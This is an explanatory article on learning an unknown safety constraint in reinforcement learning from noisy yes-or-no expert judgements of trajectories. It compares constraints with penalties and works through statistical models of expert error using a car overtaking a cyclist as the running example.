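# Learning an unknown safety constraint from noisy yes-or-no expert feedback on trajectories

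## What is the problem, and why is the constraint the unknown part?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score, or reward. In many practical tasks, the agent must also stay within some limit of safety or acceptability. Constrained reinforcement learning treats this limit as a separate constraint that the agent must satisfy while maximising the reward. Sometimes people can state the reward but not the constraint. The agent can then try to learn the constraint from an expert, who looks at examples of its behaviour and answers yes (acceptable) or no (unacceptable), occasionally making mistakes.

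Driving is the usual example. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) describes a manufacturer choosing a controller for an autonomous car. The manufacturer can easily score travel time, but may have to ask drivers and passengers whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. A passenger notices when the car gets too close to another one, but would struggle to say in general how close is too close.

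A safety constraint is hard to specify partly because what counts as safe depends on the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where a small gap is fine in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but fast driving in bad weather calls for a larger one. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. A sensor can measure the time spent off-lane, but the same swerve may be acceptable at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Any fixed penalty per second off-lane, with any fixed limit on the total, will therefore be wrong in some situations. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that a full definition of unsafe driving would have to cover every nearby vehicle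 and pedestrian, so it would take a lot of computation even if someone managed to write it, and that people differ in what they consider safe.

Problems outside driving can also have a known objective and an unknown constraint. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a cookie maker who wants the lowest-calorie recipe that at least 95% of customers like. The maker can calculate the calories from the recipe, but needs taste tests to find out whether enough customers like the cookies.

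### The constrained decision problem

At each time step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. For a car, the state is its position, heading and speed and the positions of the cars around it, and the actions are steering and accelerating. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, written ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Because chance usually plays some part, one policy can produce many trajectories, some more likely than others.

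The reward r(s, a) scores how well a step serves the task. The cost c(s, a), normally zero or more, measures how unsafe or unacceptable the step is. The threshold b is the largest total cost that is still acceptable. Behaviour that satisfies the constraint is feasible, whatever its reward. These pieces together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent has to solve this problem:

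maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

Here E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Standard methods assume that the agent observes r and c and knows b. In the problem with an expert, the agent does not observe c and often does not know b.

Many papers simplify the problem by describing each trajectory with a short list of numbers, its features φ(ξ), such as how long the car was off the street or how close it came to other cars. The total cost is then a weighted sum w·φ(ξ), and the trajectory is feasible if w·φ(ξ) ≤ b. Learning the constraint means learning the weights w, and also b if it isn't given.

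The second line of the problem is a soft constraint, which limits the average cost over trajectories. Suppose b is 25, and a policy produces a cost of 10 on nine trajectories out of ten and a cost of 100 on the tenth. The average is 19, so the policy is feasible even though one trajectory in ten goes far over the limit. A hard constraint must hold on every trajectory. Liu and colleagues call the constraint hard when b equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, because then no trajectory can fall below b to offset one that exceeds it.

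Whether a hard constraint or a limit on average cost fits better depends on the task. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) argue that safety on average is no use where a single violation could be catastrophic, and they require every step of a run to be safe with high probability. However, *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that an agent in a stochastic environment can rarely eliminate the chance of a violation, so there may be no policy that satisfies a hard constraint. Low and colleagues take a middle course that suits yes-or-no feedback well. An expert who watches one trajectory cannot judge an average cost, so Low and colleagues require that at least a fraction d of the policy's trajectories be acceptable, and they set d to 0.9 in their main experiments.

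Papers use these terms differently. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020), for instance, calls a constraint soft if the agent may break it and incur a penalty, which differs from a limit on the average.

### The query loop

The agent learns the constraint and improves its policy in alternation:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records a batch of trajectories.
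2. It picks some of them and shows them to the expert.
3. The expert answers yes or no to each.
4. The agent refits its estimate of the cost, and of the threshold if need be, to the verdicts it has collected.
5. It searches for the policy with the most reward among those that the estimate counts as feasible, and goes back to step 1.

RLSF, an algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, follows this pattern. The agent picks trajectories that contain enough states it has not yet shown to the expert, cuts them into segments, and asks the expert to judge each one. It then trains a neural network to classify individual steps as safe or unsafe, and updates the policy with the resulting costs. TraCeS, by Low and colleagues, runs a similar cycle but picks the trajectories whose predicted cost is most uncertain, and retrains its estimate after at least twenty new trajectories have been selected.

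One round of feedback is not enough because, as the agent improves, it enters states that were absent from earlier batches, where its cost estimate is most likely to be wrong. If the estimate is too low in states with high reward, the policy will tend to visit them. The next batch then includes those trajectories, and the expert has a chance to reject them.

Lindner and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the agent picks one controller from a fixed list. For each controller, it keeps an interval that very probably contains the true cost. These intervals mark some controllers as feasible and some as infeasible, and leave the rest undecided. The agent discards every undecided controller whose reward is lower than that of the best one marked feasible, asks about the others, and stops when none are left undecided. Because it knows the reward, the agent never has to determine whether a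 slow controller is safe once it has found a faster one that is.

The expert is often simulated. Chirra and colleagues used a script that computed the verdicts from the true cost, which the learning agent could not access. Low and colleagues did the same in their main experiments and added a small study with human labels.

### Why the expert answers only yes or no

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) lists what a cleaning robot should do if it learns safety from its owner: never act unsafely, even in training; learn what is safe from feedback; ask for as little feedback as possible; ask only between runs; and ask for a yes or no, because people find that more natural to give than a number. A number would seem more useful, but Chirra and colleagues, who adopt much the same list, cite earlier work in which people gave less consistent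 feedback when they had to use numbers. That seems plausible, since two passengers may agree that an overtake was unacceptable but have no common scale on which to call it a 6 or an 8.

Yes-or-no labels carry less information than numerical scores, as Bennett and colleagues illustrate with a one-dimensional case. Suppose safety decreases linearly with a quantity x, and behaviour is safe as long as the safety value is above zero. The expert has judged x = 1, 2 and 3 safe and x = 8 and 9 unsafe. The boundary could be anywhere between 3 and 8, and the agent cannot tell which values in between are safe. If the expert instead scores the same points at roughly 4, 3, 2, −3 and −4, the agent can fit a line and place the boundary near 5 without asking about any point in the gap. In the illustration, this works even though the scores are noisy and the yes-or-no labels are not. With labels alone, the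 agent has to ask about points close to the boundary, so the choice of questions matters much more.

### Why learn a constraint and not a penalty

The safety requirement is a limit on cost, and yes-or-no verdicts suit this kind of requirement because each one places a trajectory on one side of the limit. A simpler approach would be to use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise r − λc, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a weight λ. But λ sets how much reward makes up for a unit of cost, and we can't work that out from yes-or-no verdicts. For example, we can't work out from the verdict "too close" how many minutes of travel time a near miss is worth.

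Small changes in the penalty weight can have large effects. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 produced policies that earned reward but had very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that had low costs but never learned to earn reward. Finding a good weight takes trial and error. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of training a neural network with at least half of its parameters at zero. A systematic search for the right weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one.

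Sometimes no weight works. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a two-state example. An agent starts on the left or the right, and only its first step counts. On the left, it can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point on a second score. Starting on the right earns 1 point on both. The constraint is that the second score must average at least zero.

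Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. The starts on the right contribute 0.2 points on average to the second score, which offsets moving in a quarter of the starts on the left, so the best feasible policy moves with probability 25%. If we add the second score to the reward with weight λ, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. When λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the constraint. When λ is above 1, it never moves and gives up reward. At exactly 1, all policies tie, so the combined score doesn't favor 25% over any other probability. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar failure for a simple non-convex problem, and most problems in deep learning are non-convex.

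Many constrained methods also use a weight internally. The Lagrangian method, on which both RLSF and TraCeS rely, raises its weight λ while the estimated cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. But people state the threshold, and the algorithm searches for the weight. Others can also check whether the policy meets the stated threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit quantities people are willing to trade off, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

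### The driving-simulator test

Lindner and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in a simulated three-lane highway. Each run lasted 20 steps, and a policy was simply a list of 20 steering and acceleration commands. The cost was a weighted sum of six features, with the largest weight (0.8) on getting too close to other cars, 0.5 on driving backwards, 0.3 each on leaving the street and on speeding, and very small weights on lane-keeping and alignment with the road. The threshold was 1. The researchers kept the cost and the threshold fixed across three scenarios:

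- In the base scenario, the car should drive at a target speed.
- In the scenario with a different reward, it should pull over to the right of the street.
- In the scenario with a different environment, it should again hold the target speed, but three vehicles block the road.

For each scenario, they computed the best policy under reward minus λ times cost, for many values of λ, and the best policy under the constraint. The penalty needed a different λ in each scenario to get the best result with a cost below 1, while the constraint needed no adjustment. In every scenario, the constrained policy also earned more reward than the penalized policy with the smallest λ they found that gave a feasible result.

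The car did not pull over as asked when it kept the penalty from the base scenario, because that penalty was too strong for the new task. On the blocked road, the car with the penalty weighed danger against speed and tried to get through between the vehicles, while the car with the constraint stopped before it reached them.

This is good evidence that a constraint is a more robust way to store a preference, but it comes from one simulator, and the comparison used the true constraint, not one learned from verdicts. The comparison also assumed that the driving rules stay the same when the task or the traffic changes. That assumption is reasonable for "don't hit other cars" but less so for the safe gap in a highway merge, which depends on the weather. A learned constraint can transfer to new weather only if its features include the weather.

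Chirra and colleagues took a cost function learned while training a simple simulated robot, "Point", and used it unchanged to train a robot with a different body, "Doggo", on the same two tasks. On the task with a cost limit of 40, Doggo averaged a return (total reward) of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 for a robot trained with the true cost. These results are fairly close, though each average covers only three training runs. The transfer was possible only because the researchers left out all measurements of the robot's own body when they learned the cost.

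### How versions of the problem differ

Papers on this problem share the loop but make different assumptions, and their results are hard to compare without keeping track of them.

| Work | What the expert judges | Threshold on total cost | Verdicts | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | single steps | none, each step is safe or unsafe | error-free | never |
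| Wachi and colleagues | single steps | none, each step is safe or unsafe | noisy | only with small probability |
| Lindner and colleagues | whole controllers | unknown | noisy | allowed, in simulation |
| Chirra and colleagues | segments, up to whole trajectories | known | error-free | allowed |
| Low and colleagues | trajectories, or their opening parts | unknown | error-free, with extra tests under noise | allowed |

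A verdict on a single step shows exactly where the problem lies, but an expert would have to give a great many of them. Judging a whole trajectory takes less effort but leaves open which steps caused the verdict, a problem called credit assignment. Experts can also be asked different questions. Chirra and colleagues' expert rejects a segment if it contains even one unsafe state, while Low and colleagues' expert rejects a trajectory when its accumulated cost exceeds the tolerance. The first expert could therefore reject a run with one brief lapse that the second would accept.

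Chirra and colleagues argue that people often already know the threshold, as a limit on acceptable risk set in advance. Low and colleagues doubt this, since risk tolerance depends on context as much as cost does. If the cost and the threshold are both unknown, the verdicts cannot fully separate them, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's total cost and to the threshold leaves every verdict unchanged.

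Because the expert's answers can be wrong, an answer that contradicts a candidate constraint only makes that candidate less likely, by an amount that depends on a statistical model of the errors. If the expert never erred, the agent could permanently discard the candidate after one such answer.

Whether the agent may violate the constraint while learning depends mostly on where the learning happens. Lindner and colleagues allow violations because the car is in a simulator and only the final choice has to be safe. Bennett and colleagues forbid them from the start, so they must assume the agent already knows one safe policy, such as staying where it is in the case of a cleaning robot.

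Finally, the goal may be to find only the best feasible option, or to learn the whole boundary between feasible and infeasible options. Finding the best option can take fewer questions, since the agent can ignore options with low reward. But the main argument for learning a constraint is that people can reuse it when the task changes, and a partly learned constraint may not cover the new task. For example, a car that has only asked about driving fast in its lane may have little information about the right-hand edge of the street, where it has to go when someone tells it to pull over.

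## How is a noisy yes-or-no answer modelled statistically?

To weigh verdicts that may be mistaken, the agent needs a formula for the probability that the expert says yes to a given trajectory.

Write y = 1 for a yes and y = 0 for a no. The usual assumption is that y is a Bernoulli draw, which works like the toss of a biased coin: it comes out as 1 with some probability p and as 0 with probability 1 − p. Each trajectory has its own p. In most models p depends only on the trajectory's margin, the amount by which its total cost stays below the threshold:

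m(ξ) = b − w·φ(ξ)

A trajectory is feasible if its margin is zero or more.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, and the true rule is to leave a gap of at least 1.5 m. The gap g is the only feature, and the margin in metres is g − 1.5. The agent isn't given the 1.5 m threshold and has to infer it from an expert's verdicts on recorded overtakes.

Much of the research assumes a noise-free expert, so p is always 0 or 1. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, call a trajectory unsafe when its summed cost exceeds a budget, and they take the labels from the benchmark's cost function so that labelling errors don't affect their results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes a way to learn constraints from human comparisons of trajectories, and lists the assumption of noise-free feedback among its limitations.

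### Slips: a sharp boundary and a constant flip rate

The smallest change to the noise-free model is to let the expert give the wrong answer at a fixed rate ε:

P(yes) = 1 − ε  if m(ξ) ≥ 0

P(yes) = ε  if m(ξ) < 0

Noise here means slips by an expert who always knows the right answer but sometimes presses the wrong button or looks away at the wrong moment. With a flip rate of 10%, the probability of a yes is 0.1 whether the car touches the cyclist or passes at 1.4 m, and 0.9 whether the gap is 1.6 m or 5 m. The flip rate has to be below 50%, because at 50% the answers don't depend on the trajectory.

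This model fits some kinds of error well, but people very likely find 1.4 m harder to judge than a collision.

### Doubt near the boundary: logistic and probit links

A link function turns the margin into a probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The most common choice is the logistic function. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, use it for an agent that gets one yes-or-no label at the end of each run:

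P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(ξ)))

In their version, a higher w·φ(ξ) is better. A cost can be converted to this form by reversing the signs of its weights and adding a feature that always equals 1, whose weight is the threshold b. Then w·φ(ξ) is the margin.

For the cyclist, a slope of 5 per metre gives P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−5(g − 1.5))). The probability of a yes is about 0.38 at 1.4 m, 0.62 at 1.6 m and 0.99 at 2.5 m. Each extra 10 cm multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.65.

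We can derive this curve by assuming that the expert perceives the gap with some random error and says yes whenever the perceived gap is at least 1.5 m. The answer is then most uncertain when the true gap is close to 1.5 m, and becomes more predictable as the gap moves away from that threshold. *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables*, a statistics text, shows that logistic errors give the logistic link and normal errors give the probit link, P(yes) = Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the standard deviation of the error. A logistic slope of 5 per metre corresponds to an error with a standard deviation of about 36 cm.

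The logistic and probit links are nearly the same close to the boundary but differ in the tails. With the same 36 cm spread, the probability of a yes at 1.6 m is 0.62 under the logistic link and 0.61 under the probit. At 3 m, the probability of a no is about 1 in 1,800 under the logistic link and about 1 in 56,000 under the probit, so a single absurd answer distorts a probit fit more.

Other work uses one or the other, often for convenience. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search* (2019) uses the logistic form for trials that report only "feasible" or "infeasible", and notes that any other likelihood would also work. Wachi and colleagues allow any link that is known in advance, is strictly increasing, and has a slope with a positive minimum over the relevant range. The third condition means that a change in the margin always changes the probability of a yes. The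 flip-rate model fails this condition because its curve is flat everywhere except at the jump.

Treating a verdict as a comparison also leads to the logistic link. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which fine-tunes language models using human judgements, people label responses as safe or unsafe and also compare pairs of them. The cost model treats each label as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one on the safety boundary, whose cost is set to zero. The probability of an "unsafe" label is then the logistic function of the real response's cost. This lets a single model learn from both labels and comparisons.

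When costs are summed along a trajectory, the logistic link also assumes that the expert's certainty depends on the trajectory's length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, pass the summed reward of a segment through a logistic function to get the probability of a positive answer. If every step is equally good, doubling the segment's length doubles the log-odds, so the model treats the expert as much surer just because the segment is longer. That may be true of some experts, but someone who watches a ten-minute drive could easily be less sure than someone who watches ten seconds. Chirra and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each step in a segment is safe, which suits an expert who rejects a segment for one unsafe step.

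### Disagreement: the probability itself as the constraint

Sometimes answers vary only because people disagree. The low-calorie cookie in the previous section comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014), which attributes the variation in taste tests to people having different opinions and to the same person's opinion changing over time. A taster who dislikes a cookie that 95% of customers enjoy hasn't made a mistake. The quantity of interest is the fraction of people who say yes, and every verdict is a fair sample for estimating it.

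Lindner and colleagues use a version of this idea in their driving simulator. They make sure that the constraint values lie between 0 and 1 and interpret them as probabilities. Since a higher value is worse, the natural reading is that a controller with a value of 0.3 gets a no 30% of the time. If z = 1 stands for a no, then

z = w·φ(ξ) + η

where the noise η equals 1 − w·φ(ξ) when the answer is no and −w·φ(ξ) when it is yes. Its average is zero. It is also bounded, which makes it sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under some normal distribution. Ordinary linear regression and its standard confidence intervals need nothing more, so Lindner and colleagues can run the algorithm they designed for numerical feedback on yes-or-no answers without changing it. The noise is much larger, though. Its standard deviation reaches 0.5 for a controller that half the answers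 reject, compared with 0.05 in their experiments with numerical feedback.

The drawback is that the probabilities have to be linear in the features. Suppose the probability of a yes rises steadily from 0 at a gap of 0.5 m to 1 at 2.5 m. A linear model works within that range, but at 3 m it gives a probability of 1.25. If the true curve is S-shaped, a straight line can also put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the true curve is the logistic one with a slope of 5, and the agent has many verdicts at 1.6 m and 2.5 m, where the yes rates are 0.62 and 0.99, but none at other gaps. The line through those two points crosses 0.5 at about 1.3 m, so the agent would accept gaps up to 20 cm too small, and more verdicts at the same two gaps would not correct the error. The risk is lower with a fixed list of controllers, because the agent can ask about all of them and doesn't need to extrapolate.

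### What "feasible" means under each model

In the flip-rate model, feasibility is a property of the trajectory, and the answers report it with some errors. The linear model instead defines feasibility by the answers, so a trajectory is feasible if few enough people reject it. The logistic and probit links allow both interpretations. We can take the point where yes and no are equally likely as the true boundary, or we can require a higher probability of a yes.

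In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) show that a limit on the hidden function is equivalent to a limit on the probability of a yes. Level-set estimation means finding all inputs x for which an unknown function f(x) is at or below a limit γ. Letham and colleagues observe only yes-or-no outcomes, with P(yes) = Φ(f(x)). Because Φ is strictly increasing, f(x) ≤ γ holds exactly when P(yes) ≤ Φ(γ). They apply this to human perception, to find the weakest stimulus that a person can detect. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies the same model to find the set of visual changes that people can't see, which has the same mathematical form as a set of acceptable trajectories.

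The choice of probability matters a good deal for the cyclist. In all four curves below, a gap of 1.5 m has a 50% chance of a yes, but the gap needed for a 95% chance differs from curve to curve.

| Model | P(yes) at 1.0 m | at 1.4 m | at 1.6 m | at 2.5 m | Smallest gap with 95% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
| Logistic, slope 5 per metre | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.09 m |
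| Probit, same spread | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 2.10 m |
| Linear, from 0.5 m to 2.5 m | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 2.40 m |

If an expert's answers are flipped 10% of the time, no passing gap can get more than 90% approval, so requiring 95% would imply that nobody can overtake a cyclist safely. A requirement of safety with high probability, like that of Wachi and colleagues, makes sense if a "no" records a real hazard that occurs by chance, but if the "no" is the expert's mistake, the requirement rules out safe behaviour.

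The yes rate is easy to confuse with the agent's confidence about that rate. Gelbart and colleagues require both that at least 95% of people like the cookie and that the agent be sufficiently confident that this is so. If 19 out of 20 tasters like a recipe, the observed rate is exactly 95%, but that result is only about 2.8 times as likely with a true rate of 95% as with a true rate of 85%. More tasting can improve the evidence without changing the share of people who like the cookie.

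### From verdicts to a likelihood

The likelihood of a constraint is the probability of all the verdicts the agent has received, calculated as if that constraint were true. If the verdicts are independent, it is the product of their separate probabilities. Take an expert who says no at 1.0 m and yes at 1.4 m, 1.6 m and 2.5 m. If the rule is 1.5 m, the expert made one mistake, at 1.4 m, and the likelihood is

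- 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073 under the 10% flip rate, and
- 0.92 × 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.99 = 0.22 under the logistic link.

A second expert answers no at 1.0 m and 1.4 m, yes at 1.6 m, and no at 2.5 m. This expert also makes one mistake, the no at 2.5 m, but it is a stranger one. The next table compares the 1.5 m rule with a rival rule for each expert.

| Verdicts | Candidate rule | Flip rate 10% | Logistic, slope 5 |
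|---|---|---|---|
| First expert (odd yes at 1.4 m) | 1.5 m | 0.073 | 0.22 |
| First expert | 1.3 m | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Second expert (odd no at 2.5 m) | 1.5 m | 0.073 | 0.0024 |
| Second expert | 2.0 m | 0.0081 | 0.0086 |

The first expert's yes at 1.4 m makes the 1.3 m rule nine times as likely as the 1.5 m rule under the flip-rate model, but only about twice as likely under the logistic link, where a yes just inside the forbidden zone is not unusual. For the second expert, the two models rank the 1.5 m and 2.0 m rules in opposite orders. Under the flip-rate model, the 1.5 m rule is nine times as likely, because it requires one mistaken answer and the 2.0 m rule requires two. Under the logistic link, the 2.0 m rule is more than three times as likely, because a no at 2.5 m is so improbable under the 1.5 m rule that it outweighs the other answers.

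In general, if pᵢ is the predicted probability of a yes for trajectory i, the likelihood is

L(w) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ)

The exponents pick out pᵢ when the verdict is yes and 1 − pᵢ when it is no. Maximising a long product of small numbers is awkward, so we take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that the best constraint has the lowest score:

−log L(w) = −∑ᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

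Training a classifier on yes-or-no labels with the standard cross-entropy loss means looking for the maximum-likelihood constraint under a Bernoulli model, even if whoever trains it had no model of the expert in mind. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, uses this loss to train a language model to label responses as safe (0) or unsafe (1), then uses the predicted label as the response's cost. One reason it gives for using labels instead of comparisons is that a cost model trained on comparisons has to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost.

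With the logistic link in Chatterji and colleagues' form, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is ∑ᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) φ(ξᵢ). Each answer therefore affects the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability of a yes, pᵢ, and the actual answer, yᵢ (1 for yes, 0 for no). Under the 1.5 m rule, this gap is 0.62 for a no at 1.6 m and 0.99 for a no at 2.5 m.

Chatterji and colleagues add the term ‖w‖²/2 to the loss to penalise large weights. Without this penalty, the weights would grow without limit whenever some boundary separates all the yeses from all the noes, because making the curve steeper would always raise the likelihood. The term also gives the loss a single lowest point, which a computer can find reliably.

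The flip-rate model gives a much simpler loss, but one that is harder to work with. Each verdict that disagrees with the candidate constraint adds log((1 − ε)/ε), about 2.2 for a flip rate ε of 10%, and the rest of the loss is constant. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, and we can find it without knowing ε, as long as ε is below 50%. But the number of disagreements stays the same under small changes to the weights and jumps when the boundary crosses a trajectory. The gradient is therefore zero wherever it is defined, so gradient-based training can't use it. This is probably partly why the logistic link is so common even where slips are the more plausible kind of error.

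The linear model uses least squares. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) covers both linear and logistic feedback by modelling it as a general signal function of the hidden constraint value. Regression with squared loss works when the signal is the value plus sub-Gaussian noise, and logistic regression works when it is a 0-or-1 draw with log-odds given by the value. The rest of the algorithm is the same in both cases because it only requires predictions with a small total squared error.

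### Lapses and guesses

Real experts are likely to have doubts near the boundary and also to slip now and then. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, have dealt with this combination for decades. They fit a psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response at each stimulus strength x:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic or probit. The guess rate γ is the probability of a yes when there is no stimulus, and the lapse rate λ is the probability of a no when the stimulus is unmistakable. In the cyclist example, γ would be the chance that the expert approves a collision, and λ the chance that the expert rejects a gap of 5 m. The formula reduces to the earlier smooth-link model when γ and λ are zero, and to the earlier constant-flip-rate model when both equal ε and F is a step function.

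*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* points out that simulations often set λ to zero for simplicity. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show that doing this with real data can badly distort the fit. In their example, an observer does a visual detection task in six blocks of about 50 trials. In the last block, where the stimulus is strongest, the observer answers every trial correctly except the final one, when they blink and have to guess. That error lowers the block's score from 100% to 98% correct. If λ is fixed at zero, the slope of the fitted curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ is free to vary, its estimate is 0.014 and the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged.

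The cause is the logarithm in the loss, which makes the penalty for a single wrong answer grow without limit as the predicted probability of a correct answer approaches 1. Flattening the whole curve is the only way to reduce this penalty. Wichmann and Hill exaggerated the effect by choosing a sampling scheme with one point far above the rest, but an agent that asks about both borderline and obvious trajectories would produce the same kind of data. They add that the argument applies equally to the lower end of the curve in yes-or-no tasks.

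The second cyclist expert's answers show the same effect on the boundary's position. Suppose one answer in ten is a coin toss, so that γ and λ are both 0.05, and the other nine follow the logistic curve. The probability of the no at 2.5 m under the 1.5 m rule then rises from 0.007 to 0.056. The likelihood becomes 0.018 for the 1.5 m rule and 0.016 for the 2.0 m rule, so the stray answer no longer moves the boundary outwards.

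Work on learning from human comparisons uses the same correction. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people chose the better of two short clips, assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error doesn't shrink to zero even when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier paper didn't explain the 10% figure, and fits the rate to the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, has separate settings for how sharply a teacher distinguishes good clips from bad ones and how likely the teacher is to flip the answer.

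Error rates are easier to interpret when the two settings are kept separate. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people's comparisons were wrong 12% to 37% of the time. Such a figure depends on how hard the questions were, so it is not a direct estimate of the flip rate. An expert with the logistic curve above would be wrong 38% of the time on gaps of 1.4 m and 1.6 m, and less than 1% of the time on gaps of 0.5 m and 2.5 m. An error rate from one set of trajectories is therefore a poor guide to another set unless we know how much of it comes from slips.

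Wichmann and Hill restrict the lapse rate λ to between 0 and 0.06, because a fit can overestimate it when the data include no easy cases. They think an observer who really lapses more than 6% of the time needs encouragement or replacement. For a test of the eye's sensitivity to light, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* limits false positives to 5% and lapses to 1%. These limits come from controlled experiments with attentive observers, and would probably be too strict for someone who has already labelled hundreds of driving clips.

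A more direct method is to include catch trials, questions with an obvious answer. *Psychophysics with children* describes an experiment with 16 catch trials per participant. Most participants got them all right, and most of the others made one or two errors. The paper equates one error in 16 with a lapse rate of 12.5%, twice the error rate, presumably because someone who isn't paying attention still guesses right half the time. For the car, catch trials would be overtakes with several metres to spare and overtakes that end in a collision.

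Errors on easy questions are not always lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses the term only for errors that remain however strong the stimulus is, because someone with poor sensitivity can also get the easiest case wrong when the stimuli cover a narrow range. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* reports that earlier trials can also influence later choices in a way that looks like inattention. If this happens with driving clips, the verdicts aren't independent, and multiplying their probabilities overstates the evidence.

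### What verdicts cannot identify

Some quantities stay unknown however many verdicts the agent collects, because different values predict exactly the same answers.

Yes-or-no answers can't determine the scale of the cost. Suppose P(yes) = μ(k(b − w·φ(ξ))), where μ is a link function and k is the expert's sharpness. If we double w and b and halve k, P(yes) stays the same. For example, a cost of 1 per missing metre with a sharpness of 5 gives the same curve as a cost of 5 per missing metre with a sharpness of 1. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Bunch's *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* states that choices reveal only differences in utility, and that the scale of those differences can't be determined. The standard convention is to set k to 1 and let w absorb the expert's sharpness.

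This convention does no harm when we only want to find the boundary, because the ratio of b to w still gives 1.5 m. It causes problems when the learned cost is used for other purposes. If two experts hold the same rule and one is twice as sharp, the sharper expert's learned costs will be twice as large, and adding the two experts' costs would give that expert double weight. We also can't apply a threshold stated in other units, such as an expected number of injuries, to the learned cost. The convention also means that any limit on the weights is an assumption about the expert. Chatterji and colleagues assume that ‖w‖ is at most B and that ‖φ(ξ)‖ is at most 1, so the log-odds can't exceed B in magnitude. With B = 2.2, the expert has at least about a 10% chance of giving either answer on every trajectory.

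The models differ in how much of the cost they can recover. With a known smooth link, verdicts show how far apart two trajectories are in cost, in units of the expert's uncertainty. With a constant flip rate, they show only which side of the boundary each trajectory is on, so the agent can't learn that a 1.4 m gap is better than a collision. The linear model's values are probabilities, so their scale is fixed, but they measure how many people object, not how dangerous the overtake is. If the link is unknown and the cost function is flexible, such as a neural network, a change in the link can undo any stretching of the cost, so the agent can learn only the ordering of trajectories and their yes rates.

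The position of the boundary is similarly hard to identify from the answers. If an expert privately adds 30 cm to a 1.5 m rule, their verdicts look exactly like those of an unbiased expert who applies a 1.8 m rule. In the formula, the bias adds to b, and only the sum affects the answers. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment that produced such a bias on purpose. Observers judged whether a blob was above or below a line, and in one condition they had to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. The curve shifted without a detectable change in slope, so the bias could not be identified from the curve's shape. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* gives the general reason, which is that responses show where a person's criterion lies relative to their internal impressions, but not where either lies in absolute terms.

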